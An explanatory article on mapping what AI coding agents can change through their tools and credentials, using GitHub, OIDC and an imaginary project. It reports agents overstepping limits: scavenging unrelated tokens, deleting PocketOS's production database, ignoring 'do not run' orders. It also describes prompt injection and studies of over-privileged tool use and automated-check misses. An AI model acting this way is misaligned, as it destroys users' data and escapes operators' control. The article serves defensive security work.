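# Privilege mapping for AI agents: finding which connected tools can change code, policy and deployments

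## What permissions does an AI agent hold, and where do they come from?

Privilege mapping means tracing what an account or program can change in a computer system, directly or through other accounts and programs. For an AI agent, which is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, the mapping starts with those tools. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as "create a pull request" or "run a shell command". Most tools act with a credential, a token or key that gives its holder certain permissions. A privilege map records agents, tools, credentials and resources, and the chains of permissions that lead to changes in source code, the rules that protect the code, or the software in production.

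It can be hard to tell whose authority an AI agent is acting on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) lists four parties, who may all be different: the user who asked for the task, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credential, and the service that receives the request.

### One request, from task to repository

Tidetable is an imaginary project that calculates tide times and shows them on a public website. Two people, Ana and Ben, maintain it. Its files and their full history are stored in a repository on GitHub, a code-hosting platform. A branch is a separate line of changes within the repository, and the `main` branch holds the version that website visitors get. To change the program, a contributor saves edits on another branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge those edits into `main`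 after others have had a chance to review them. A tag is a fixed name for one point in the history, usually a version number. The repository's contents, branches and tags make up the project's code state.

Ana notices that the website shows high tide an hour late in summer. She asks her coding agent to fix the bug and open a pull request. Her agent reaches GitHub through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to agents. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the exchange. The agent's software, the client, sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The server may add notes on how a tool behaves, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. The model reads this list alongside Ana's request, picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The client then sends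 a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs, the server runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model, which decides what to do next.

So far the model has produced only text. The repository changes when the tool server sends its own request to GitHub with a credential attached, in this case a personal access token that Ana created from her account and pasted into the server's settings. GitHub then makes two checks, which Surapani and colleagues distinguish. Authentication establishes whose token it is. Authorization determines whether that token permits this operation on this repository, and a valid token can fail this check. GitHub never receives Ana's sentence about the summer bug, so if the token permits its holder to create branches, GitHub creates the branch even if Ana didn't want one.

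In the July 2026 version of MCP, every request includes the client's name and version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These identify the software making the call, but GitHub still uses the token to decide what to allow. The standard also lets a server shorten its tool list to match the caller's scopes, which are the operations and resources that a credential covers. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any tool call.

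An agent's token can grant far more access than its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a user who connects an agent to GitHub's own MCP server with a classic personal access token that carries the broad `repo` scope. With that token, the agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work wherever the user has access. The agent needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise one repository's open issues (the project's public list of bugs and requests). A narrower token would be enough for that summary, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the task after that might concern another repository. People understandably hand over the broad token and leave it in place.

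Surapani and colleagues arrange the holders of authority in layers: the human user, the operator who configures the agent and supplies its credentials, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the services the agents use. In a well-formed system, each layer passes on no more authority than it received. Ana is both user and operator. In a larger company, a platform team would be the operator, and the person typing the request might not know which credential the tool server holds.

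### From a merged change to a running website

After the fix is merged into `main`, the website still has to be updated, and most projects automate that step. Continuous integration means building and testing every proposed change automatically, and continuous deployment means releasing the changes that pass. On GitHub both run as workflows. GitHub describes a workflow as an automated sequence of jobs that a project defines in a file in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder. Each job runs on a machine called a runner and consists of steps, which are either shell commands or ready-made components. A person, a schedule or an event such as a new pull request can start the workflow. The workflow file is part of the code state like any other file, so a change to the code can also change the automation.

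Tidetable has two workflows. The test workflow runs on every pull request. The release workflow runs after a merge into `main`. It builds the website, uploads it to a cloud provider, and publishes the tide calculator as a package on a public registry, where other programmers download it. A project's deployment state is what it has built, what it has published and what it is running, along with the pipelines and cloud resources that determine these. Ana and Ben also require a review before anyone merges into `main`. Rules like this (branch protection, access policies, an agent's own settings) make up the project's policy state.

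GitHub also creates a credential for each job when it starts, called the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. According to GitHub, the token belongs to an app that GitHub installs on the repository when someone turns workflows on. It works only in that repository and expires when the job finishes or when it reaches its maximum lifetime, which is six hours on GitHub's machines and 24 hours on machines the project runs itself. The workflow file can declare what the token may do, for example read the code and write to issues. If a job uses this token to push new code, the push does not start further workflows, to guard against endless loops. The token can still start workflows through `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, two events that exist for that purpose.

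The job token does not give access to the cloud provider or the package registry. For those, projects have traditionally used secrets, which are encrypted values that GitHub stores for a repository, an organisation or an environment (a named deployment target such as "production") and passes to the jobs that reference them. Ana stored two, a cloud key and a registry token. Both are release credentials, meaning that whoever holds them can publish or deploy. Neither appears in the tool list of Ana's coding agent, but the release workflow will use them to release whatever code reaches `main`.

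### Four sources of an agent's authority

In the simplest arrangement, the agent borrows a user's login. Ana's agent works with her own token, or with a session she has already opened, and can reach whatever that login can reach. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard for trading one security token for another, calls this impersonation, because the agent is indistinguishable from the user within the rights the token covers. If the agent opens a pull request, GitHub's log will record that Ana opened it. A token with a small scope, a short life or a single use can limit the damage, but it can still identify only Ana. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowed logins altogether. He also recalls the costliest agent incident he had seen that year, in which agents on one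 engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours.

In the scheme of Jones and colleagues, a delegated token names the user whose rights are being used and, in a separate field, the agent using them. Thakker's rule for agents that do tasks for one person follows the same idea. The agent may do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the log shows both names. Of the four arrangements, this one gives the most information to anyone who later investigates what happened, but it is applied unevenly in practice. The standard lets the issuing service decide whether to put both names in a token. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard from April, notes that the existing specifications provide the necessary components but no consistent way to record who acts for whom across the common token formats. A privilege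 map therefore has to record, for each service, whether the agent's name is kept alongside the user's.

An agent can also have its own identity, one of the non-human identities (accounts, apps, keys and tokens used by software) that most organisations already have in large numbers. Thakker would use this for an agent that sorts support tickets for the whole business, with permission to read the queue and to write only routing and labels. The log then records the agent but not the person who prompted it, unless somebody arranges to record that separately. A second problem, long known in computer security as the confused deputy, is that an intermediary can use its own authority for somebody who lacks it. If Tidetable's agent could merge pull requests under its own identity and took requests from anyone in the project's chat room, everyone in the room could in effect merge, even if their own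 GitHub accounts lacked that permission.

The remaining source of permissions is credentials that happen to be stored where the agent runs. An agent with a shell tool on Ana's laptop may have access to a settings file with passwords, an SSH key (a login key for remote machines) or a file of cloud credentials. Nobody granted these to the agent, and no tool description mentions them. When the agent uses one, the log shows the credential's owner, which may be Ana or an account that several people and machines share. Even a setup with short-lived tokens can have this problem. Thakker advises checking what is stored with the token, because a refresh token, which its holder can repeatedly exchange for new tokens, amounts to a long-lived secret.

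One remedy is a proxy that attaches the credential to each outgoing call, so that the agent never holds it. The agent then can't leak the credential, but it can still use it. Thakker warns that a proxy that attaches credentials to any request it receives is itself a confused deputy. If several agents share one credential behind the proxy, they also look identical in the logs.

An agent can get permissions through several of these arrangements at once. Ana's agent has her token through the tool server and her SSH key through the shell. If she ran it inside a workflow, it would also have the job token.

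### How a workflow exchanges its identity for a credential

Ana's cloud key exists in two places, at the cloud provider and among the repository's secrets, and it stays valid until someone replaces it. OpenID Connect (OIDC) makes the stored copy unnecessary. It is a standard by which one service issues signed statements about an identity and another service verifies them. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the exchange, which for Tidetable would go as follows:

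1. Ana tells the cloud provider to accept signed tokens from GitHub, and states which workflows may take on a particular cloud role, in this case one that can update the website.
2. When the release job runs, GitHub generates a signed token for that job. The token contains claims, which are statements such as the repository, the branch, the workflow file, the run number and the account that started the run.
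3. A step in the job requests this token and presents it to the cloud provider.
4. The provider compares the claims with Ana's conditions. If they match, it returns a new access token, valid only for the duration of the job.

The identity token itself can be very short-lived. In GitHub's sample it expires 300 seconds after issue.

The conditions determine which jobs can use the cloud role. Cloud providers usually test the subject claim, a line of text that GitHub assembles from facts about the job. Under the patterns in GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the subject for a job on the main branch of Tidetable would be `repo:ana/tidetable:ref:refs/heads/main`. If the job names an environment, the subject ends in `environment:production` instead and omits the branch, so a condition that tests only the subject no longer ties the cloud role to `main`. GitHub requires at least one condition because,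 without any, a stranger's repository could request access tokens for Ana's cloud.

Until recently, the default subject identified the owner and repository only by name. GitHub (2026) explained in April that someone who took over an abandoned name could produce the same subject and perhaps reach cloud resources that still trusted the earlier owner. Repositories created after July 15, 2026 have permanent ID numbers in the subject. Older repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in to the new one, rename them or transfer them.

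OIDC removes a key that an agent might find and copy, but the cloud role remains, and any job that meets the role's conditions can use it. If Ana's only condition is that the job runs from Tidetable's main branch, anyone who can get a changed workflow file onto `main` can act in her cloud account with that role.

Under the more general token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, a token requested with several scopes for several services carries every combination of the two. A client that asks for "read" and "write" at "staging" and "production" therefore gets a token that can write to production. The exchange is a one-time event that creates no close tie between the old token and the new one, so the protocol does not guarantee that revoking the old token also revokes the new one.

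### Least privilege and effective authority

The usual standard for judging an agent's permissions is least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse.

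Agents can also be misused through prompt injection, which Saltzer and Schroeder did not have to consider. An outsider places instructions in material the agent reads, such as an issue or a web page, and the agent follows them. The outsider needs no credential because the agent acts with its own.

Least privilege is also harder to specify for an agent than for an ordinary program. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user telling an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another code-hosting platform. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and should have access to nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then it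 has read text that strangers may have written. A fixed set of permissions that covers every task an agent might get will therefore be too broad for nearly all of them.

Measuring the excess requires separate terms for the different things people tend to call "access". The table below follows Parkinson and colleagues in defining permission, grant, credential and effective authority. Declared permission is the written counterpart to effective authority.

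| Term | Meaning | In Tidetable |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | One authorised operation on one resource | Write to the contents of the Tidetable repository |
| Grant | A policy decision that confers one or more permissions | Ana's choice of the `repo` scope for her token |
| Credential | A token or key that represents granted permissions or lets its holder use them | The token in the tool server's settings |
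| Declared permission | What a configuration file, scope list or tool description says an agent may do | "Read issues" and "create a pull request" in the agent's tool list |
| Effective authority | Every operation on every resource that the agent can cause at a given time, directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach | Everything the token permits in all of Ana's repositories, and whatever her SSH key opens |

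Suppose Ana disables every tool in the tool server that can write. The agent's declared permissions are now read-only, but the token in the settings file hasn't changed. If the agent's shell tool can open that file, the agent has the same effective authority as before. Only a token with narrower permissions, or a shell that cannot reach the file, would reduce that authority.

The words "at a given time" in the definition also matter, because what an agent can do may change even when nobody touches its settings or credentials. Suppose Ana's token allows the agent to merge, and Ben adds a release workflow to Tidetable, which had none before. From then on, the agent can cause a public release.

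Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to find out whether a user, O'Hara, could access a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change the list of who has access, whether O'Hara may change who may change that list, and so on. An agent that cannot merge into `main` but can edit the rule protecting `main` is like a user who has no access to a file but can change its access list.

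Parkinson and colleagues face the same difficulty with their proposal for a central issuer that gives agents short-lived permissions and keeps count of them. They say their most demanding assumption is that every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer. The issuer's count leaves out credentials inside tools, tokens that tool servers keep, and confused deputies. They still consider it a research question how to account soundly for everything an agent can cause.

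## Why is it not enough to review the access of human users?

Many organisations run regular access reviews, in which a manager checks whether each person on a list still needs their permissions. At Tidetable, the list would contain only Ana and Ben. Both maintain the project and need to write to the repository, so the reviewer would leave their access unchanged. Ana's coding agent uses her token but would not appear on the list, so the reviewer would judge the token's permissions only by what Ana does with them.

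The argument for including agents, and other software that holds credentials, runs as follows:

1. People leave many of their permissions unused.
2. An agent may use any permission it holds, including those its user has forgotten.
3. An agent acts on text that strangers have written.
4. An agent can finish a damaging action before anyone has time to step in.
5. A permission that was harmless while only a person used it may therefore be dangerous once an agent holds it, and a review has to cover agents and their credentials as well as people.

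Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, which found that identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. "Identities" usually includes software accounts, so the figure is only rough evidence about people. For example, Ana can delete every repository she owns but has never done it. She knows which ones matter, and if she were unsure she would ask Ben. An access list doesn't show this restraint and judgment, and her agent doesn't inherit them.

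Text written by strangers can contain instructions that an agent then follows, which is called prompt injection. Parkinson and colleagues mention a reported case in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Agents can also do damage quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Claude tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check caught the commands before they ran.

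### How often do agents choose the broader tool?

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use permissions they don't need by running eleven models through 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could complete it alone. For a question about somebody's calendar, a narrow tool might read only the calendar, while a broad one might open the whole workspace, including emails and files. Two language models checked from the tool descriptions that each tool was sufficient, and human experts then discarded scenarios where a narrow tool fell short or the difference in privilege was unclear.

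The researchers also made narrow tools fail temporarily, with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent could then retry, pick another narrow tool, switch to a broad one or stop, within a limit of five turns. A case counted as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before it had tried every narrow one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made it much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 cases, but it chose one in 13 cases after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Rates were among the highest on infrastructure tasks, such as finding out why part of a server cluster has crashed. Most models were more likely to take administrator rights or skip a safety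 check than to extend an action to more users or systems.

These rates depend on the study's design. The narrow tools were always sufficient, but an agent that has just seen two of them fail has some reason to doubt the third. The models also differ too much for a single rate to describe agents in general, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since. Still, the argument requires only that an agent may use any permission it holds, and even the model with the lowest rate, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, used a broad tool in 6% of the coding tasks and 7.1% of the infrastructure tasks.

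In the simulation, the broad tools were at least on the agent's list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an agent that went outside its list, in an example adapted from the company's incident log. The agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching settings files and environment variables for other tokens it could use.

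### The PocketOS deletion

A month later, an agent behaving the same way deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.

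The agent came across a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. With a single request to Railway, it deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. But it could perform any operation available through Railway's programming interface, including deleting production volumes. Crane says that nothing warned him of this when he created the token, and that he would never have stored it had he known. In his view, every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unrestricted access.

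Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms what the token could do but gives a different reason for it. Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path led to too much access. Narrower tokens did exist, contrary to Crane's complaint, but the limits Abdelwahab describes apply to where a token works. Abdelwahab mentions none that would restrict a token to one kind of operation, such as editing domains, so a token for the production project might well have allowed the same deletion.

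A user who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested through the older API took effect immediately. Deployment scripts had long relied on that API, and it handled the agent's request as it would have handled a script's.

The backups seemed to be gone too. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself, and the newest copy PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars that the businesses had no record of. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had spread to the backup records, making the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

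Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS recovered and how quickly. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote in his post that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also said 30 minutes, counted from when he and Crane connected, so both accounts can be right. Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports a restoration "apparently in full". Techzine reports that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, but its article matches Crane's first post and does not mention the later restoration. Full recovery is therefore more likely, though the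 evidence for it comes from the two companies involved. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface, and to the backups.

No outsider planted instructions in this case. A review of PocketOS's staff access would have found a founder with full control of his own company's hosting account, which is normal. To find the risk, a reviewer would have had to check what the token in that file could do and which programs could read the file.

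### "A delegated agent can do no more than its user"

A properly delegated agent can do only what both it and its user are permitted to do, so Ana's permissions are an upper limit on her agent's, and cutting hers would cut the agent's as well. Reviewing her permissions is still not enough, because they may allow actions she would never take, and someone other than Ana may be steering the agent within that limit.

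The confused deputy problem describes how that happens. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a story he calls "nearly true" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

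The user had no right to change the billing file and never touched it directly. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission attached to its own directory. It could not specify which one it was using for a given write.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds them all inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in its own directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put a file there. It could check for the billing file by name, but somebody would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch explicitly between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, references that each identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler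 a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

Ana's agent is in the compiler's position. Suppose she asks it to summarise Tidetable's open issues, and a stranger has written one of them to make the agent change a file. Unlike Hardy's user, the stranger doesn't need an account on the machine where the program runs. The agent has the same token for Ana's request and the stranger's, so if it follows the stranger's text, GitHub receives a valid request from Ana's account. An access review would miss this because it would correctly record that the stranger cannot write to the repository.

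Metere (2026) makes the same diagnosis of MCP in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*. A typical client gives the model every tool a server advertises, so connecting to a mail server to search messages may also give the model a tool that deletes them. Metere's company, Enclawed, has a commercial interest in the problem because it makes software that restricts each server to a list of approved tools, but the mechanism is the one Hardy described.

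An agent can also have authority that nobody delegated to it, which the objection doesn't account for. At PocketOS, nobody had delegated the domain token to the agent, but it was in a file the agent could read.

Hardy also notes that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became unsafe later, when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. To notice this, a reviewer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

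### "A person approves every action"

Many coding agents ask before they run a command. If a person reads each action before approving it, the agent's permissions matter less.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. Most commands are routine and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39% of the plans, so the same people do push back when asked a question they can usefully answer.

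Anthropic's August article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have taken more care with their own projects, since a mistake in the test environment had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is far below what reliable review would require.

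Many users don't see the prompts. According to the same article, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

Reviewing each request carefully would not always help either. The request that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume by a string of letters and digits. A reviewer could not have told from the request whether the volume belonged to staging or production, or that the token came from an unrelated file. To decide whether to approve it, they would have needed to know what the token could reach, which a privilege map records.

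Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. But in the March evaluation, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the check treated that as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

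### "The agent has written instructions"

PocketOS had safety rules in its project settings, and Cursor has its own. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused the action, but it does show which rules the agent had been given. The one it quoted at length prohibits destructive commands to git, the program that manages a repository's history, unless the user explicitly requests them. It doesn't mention cloud storage. A careful human colleague would probably see that deleting a database is worse than overwriting a branch, but anyone who relies on written rules depends on the agent making that inference every time.

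Plainer instructions can also fail. Crane recalls a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

Instructions do have some effect. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They compared agents that received no guidance with agents that received an instruction to use the least privilege, a label on each tool showing its privilege and cost, or both. Another group got labels with irrelevant information, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect. The privilege labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, and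 the irrelevant ones did not. On most models, though, the privilege labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a broad tool until the agent had tried the narrow ones. With labels and instruction together, the share of tasks that agents completed without any broad tool rose on seven of the eight models. In the best configuration, it rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

That is a real improvement, but it still leaves almost half of the tasks without a safe completion. Yang and colleagues likewise found that prompts gave only limited protection once tools started to fail, and got better results by training a model to prefer narrow tools. All of these measures change how often an agent uses a permission, but they don't remove the permission. An outsider who gets text into the agent's context can also try to persuade it to ignore its instructions, but the agent still can't take an action that its token doesn't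 permit.

### "The fault lies with whoever set the permissions"

Amazon made this objection publicly after the Financial Times reported on a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to one AWS system in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon employees told the newspaper that this was the second disruption in recent months to involve AI tools. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

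Amazon replied in a statement that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said that a role had the wrong permissions and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

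The two accounts differ on the size of the incident and which cause to emphasize, but they are compatible on the sequence of events. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the newspaper's report already included Amazon's position that this was user error. TechRadar's opinion article *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers* adds that Kiro usually needs approval from two people before it acts, and that the misconfigured controls gave it broader permissions than intended.

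If Amazon is entirely right, a role allowed more than its owners believed and nobody noticed until an agent used it, which is a reason to examine the roles that agents can use. To prevent the next incident, an organisation needs to know what each role permits, whoever was to blame for misconfiguring it. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to production, is consistent with this. Similarly, in the PocketOS case, a person created and stored the token, and the mistake did no harm until the agent found the file.

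The objection does rule out concluding from these two incidents that agents cause more accidents than people with the same permissions would. Two cases don't establish a rate, and people delete production systems too. Later reporting leaves AI's role in a wider set of incidents at Amazon unclear. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

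### What NIST and Microsoft ask for

Official guidance in the United States is still at the consultation stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used security standards, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST asks industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that work with limited supervision, and proposes a project to adapt existing access management to these agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously,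 according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

Metere points out that organisations following SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, are already expected to enforce least privilege and keep an audit record of access decisions. They can hardly do either for an agent they have not identified.

Microsoft recommends treating every agent as a "first-class principal", with its own identity in the access system, as an employee has. The identity should have a named human owner and a written purpose, and no other agent should share its secrets. Roles should match small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, with separate roles for reading and writing. When a job needs more, the agent should get the extra permission for a limited time and lose it automatically when the job ends. Each service the agent calls should check the agent's permissions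 again rather than rely on a check by an earlier system.

Microsoft recommends logging every action with the agent, the role it used, the resource, the change, and any user it was acting for. It also advises teams to practise disabling an agent and cancelling its tokens before an emergency.

At PocketOS, a dedicated identity limited to staging would have given the agent no right to delete a production volume. But the other token would still have been in the file, and an agent that used it would have acted with the founder's authority. Microsoft's advice to start with an inventory of agent identities therefore covers only part of the problem unless the inventory also includes the credentials each agent can reach.

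Microsoft also warns that an agent's permissions can grow without anyone deciding that they should. For example, a team might give an agent a read-only role to find faults, then decide that it should repair them too, and grant broader access than the repairs require. An agent's connections to, for instance, a mailbox, a document store, a ticket queue and a repository can each seem harmless on their own, but the agent may be able to combine them into actions that nobody approved as a whole. Microsoft therefore recommends analysing an agent's permissions together as well as role by role.

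## Which permissions can change code, policy or deployments?

A reviewer who follows Microsoft's advice to analyse an agent's permissions together has to know what each one can change. The names of permissions and roles don't reliably show this. GitHub's `id-token: write` permission changes nothing on GitHub, and an account with the Read role can sometimes approve a release to production.

A more reliable method is to ask what the service changes as soon as the agent uses the permission, and then what other programs, rules or people do as a result. The first answer is usually in the platform's documentation. The second depends on how a project is set up, so a general table can only list possibilities.

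### Code, policy and deployment state

Code state includes every branch of a repository, because automated jobs can also run from unmerged branches. It includes the program itself, its test scripts and build settings, and the list of outside packages it needs.

At Tidetable, policy state includes the review rule and the conditions on Ana's cloud role. Deployment state includes the website, the package, the workflow runs in progress and the stored credentials that the release job uses.

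Editing a GitHub repository's `CODEOWNERS` file changes code and, once the edit reaches `main`, policy too. The file names code owners, the people responsible for particular files, and branch protection can require their approval for changes to those files.

### GitHub's repository roles

GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, from least to most access: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. Tidetable started in Ana's personal account, where the only roles are owner and collaborator, so suppose she and Ben have moved it to an organisation.

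On GitHub, the Write role grants most of the permissions that can change code, policy or deployments. An account with this role can push code, merge pull requests, edit `CODEOWNERS`, edit and run workflows, replace the secrets those workflows use, and publish packages. An account with the Maintain role can also push to protected branches and choose what to publish on GitHub Pages, GitHub's web hosting service. Only an account with the Admin role can change branch protection, give other people access or add deploy keys, which are login keys for a single repository.

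An account with the Write role can also satisfy some rules without changing them. Its approval counts towards a required review. If Ana's agent opens a pull request with her token and Ben's agent approves it with his, the agents satisfy Tidetable's review rule even though neither Ana nor Ben has looked at the change. The same role can create status checks, the pass or fail marks that a rule may require before a merge. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for protected branches*, an administrator can require a check to come from a particular app or accept it from any source. If the administrator accepts any source, an agent with Write can report that the tests passed.

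Read, GitHub's lowest repository role, doesn't allow changes to code, but it can be enough to approve a deployment. An environment can have up to six users or teams as required reviewers of its deployments. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deployment environments* states that these reviewers need only read access and that only one of them has to approve.

### What each token permission changes

A token cannot grant more access than its owner's role allows, but it can grant less. Besides classic tokens like Ana's, GitHub offers fine-grained tokens, which the owner can limit to chosen repositories and permissions.

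The `repo` scope on Ana's token lets her agent read private code and, because she is an administrator, also change or delete the production environment's protection rules. With a fine-grained token, Ana could grant either ability without the other, because reading files requires Contents (read) and changing an environment requires Administration (write).

The table covers the main GitHub permissions. `id-token: write` is a permission for workflow jobs and is not available for personal tokens. Fine-grained personal tokens do not yet work with GitHub Packages, so an agent that publishes there needs a classic token or a job token.

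| Permission | What it changes directly | What it can change indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Issues (write) | Issues, comments and labels | Code, if an agent acts on the text; deployments, if a label starts a job |
| Pull requests (write) | Proposed merges and their reviews | Code, if a review supplies the approval a merge needs |
| Commit statuses (write) | Pass or fail marks on a version of the code | Code, if a rule accepts the mark as a passed test |
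| Contents (write) | Code: files, branches, tags and merges | Deployments that start from a push, merge or tag; policy stored in files |
| Workflows (write), with Contents (write) | Code: the workflow files | Deployments, through the secrets and cloud roles that jobs can use |
| Actions (write) | Workflow runs: starts, repeats or cancels them | Deployments, including a return to an older version |
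| Secrets (write) | Deployment state: stored credentials | Where and whether later releases go out |
| Environments (write) | Deployment state: an environment's secrets and variables | How later releases behave |
| Administration (write) | Policy: access, branch protection, environment rules | Code and deployments, once a rule is looser |
| Packages (write) | Deployment state: published packages | The software of everyone who installs them |
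| `id-token: write` | Nothing | Whatever a cloud role allows the job to change |

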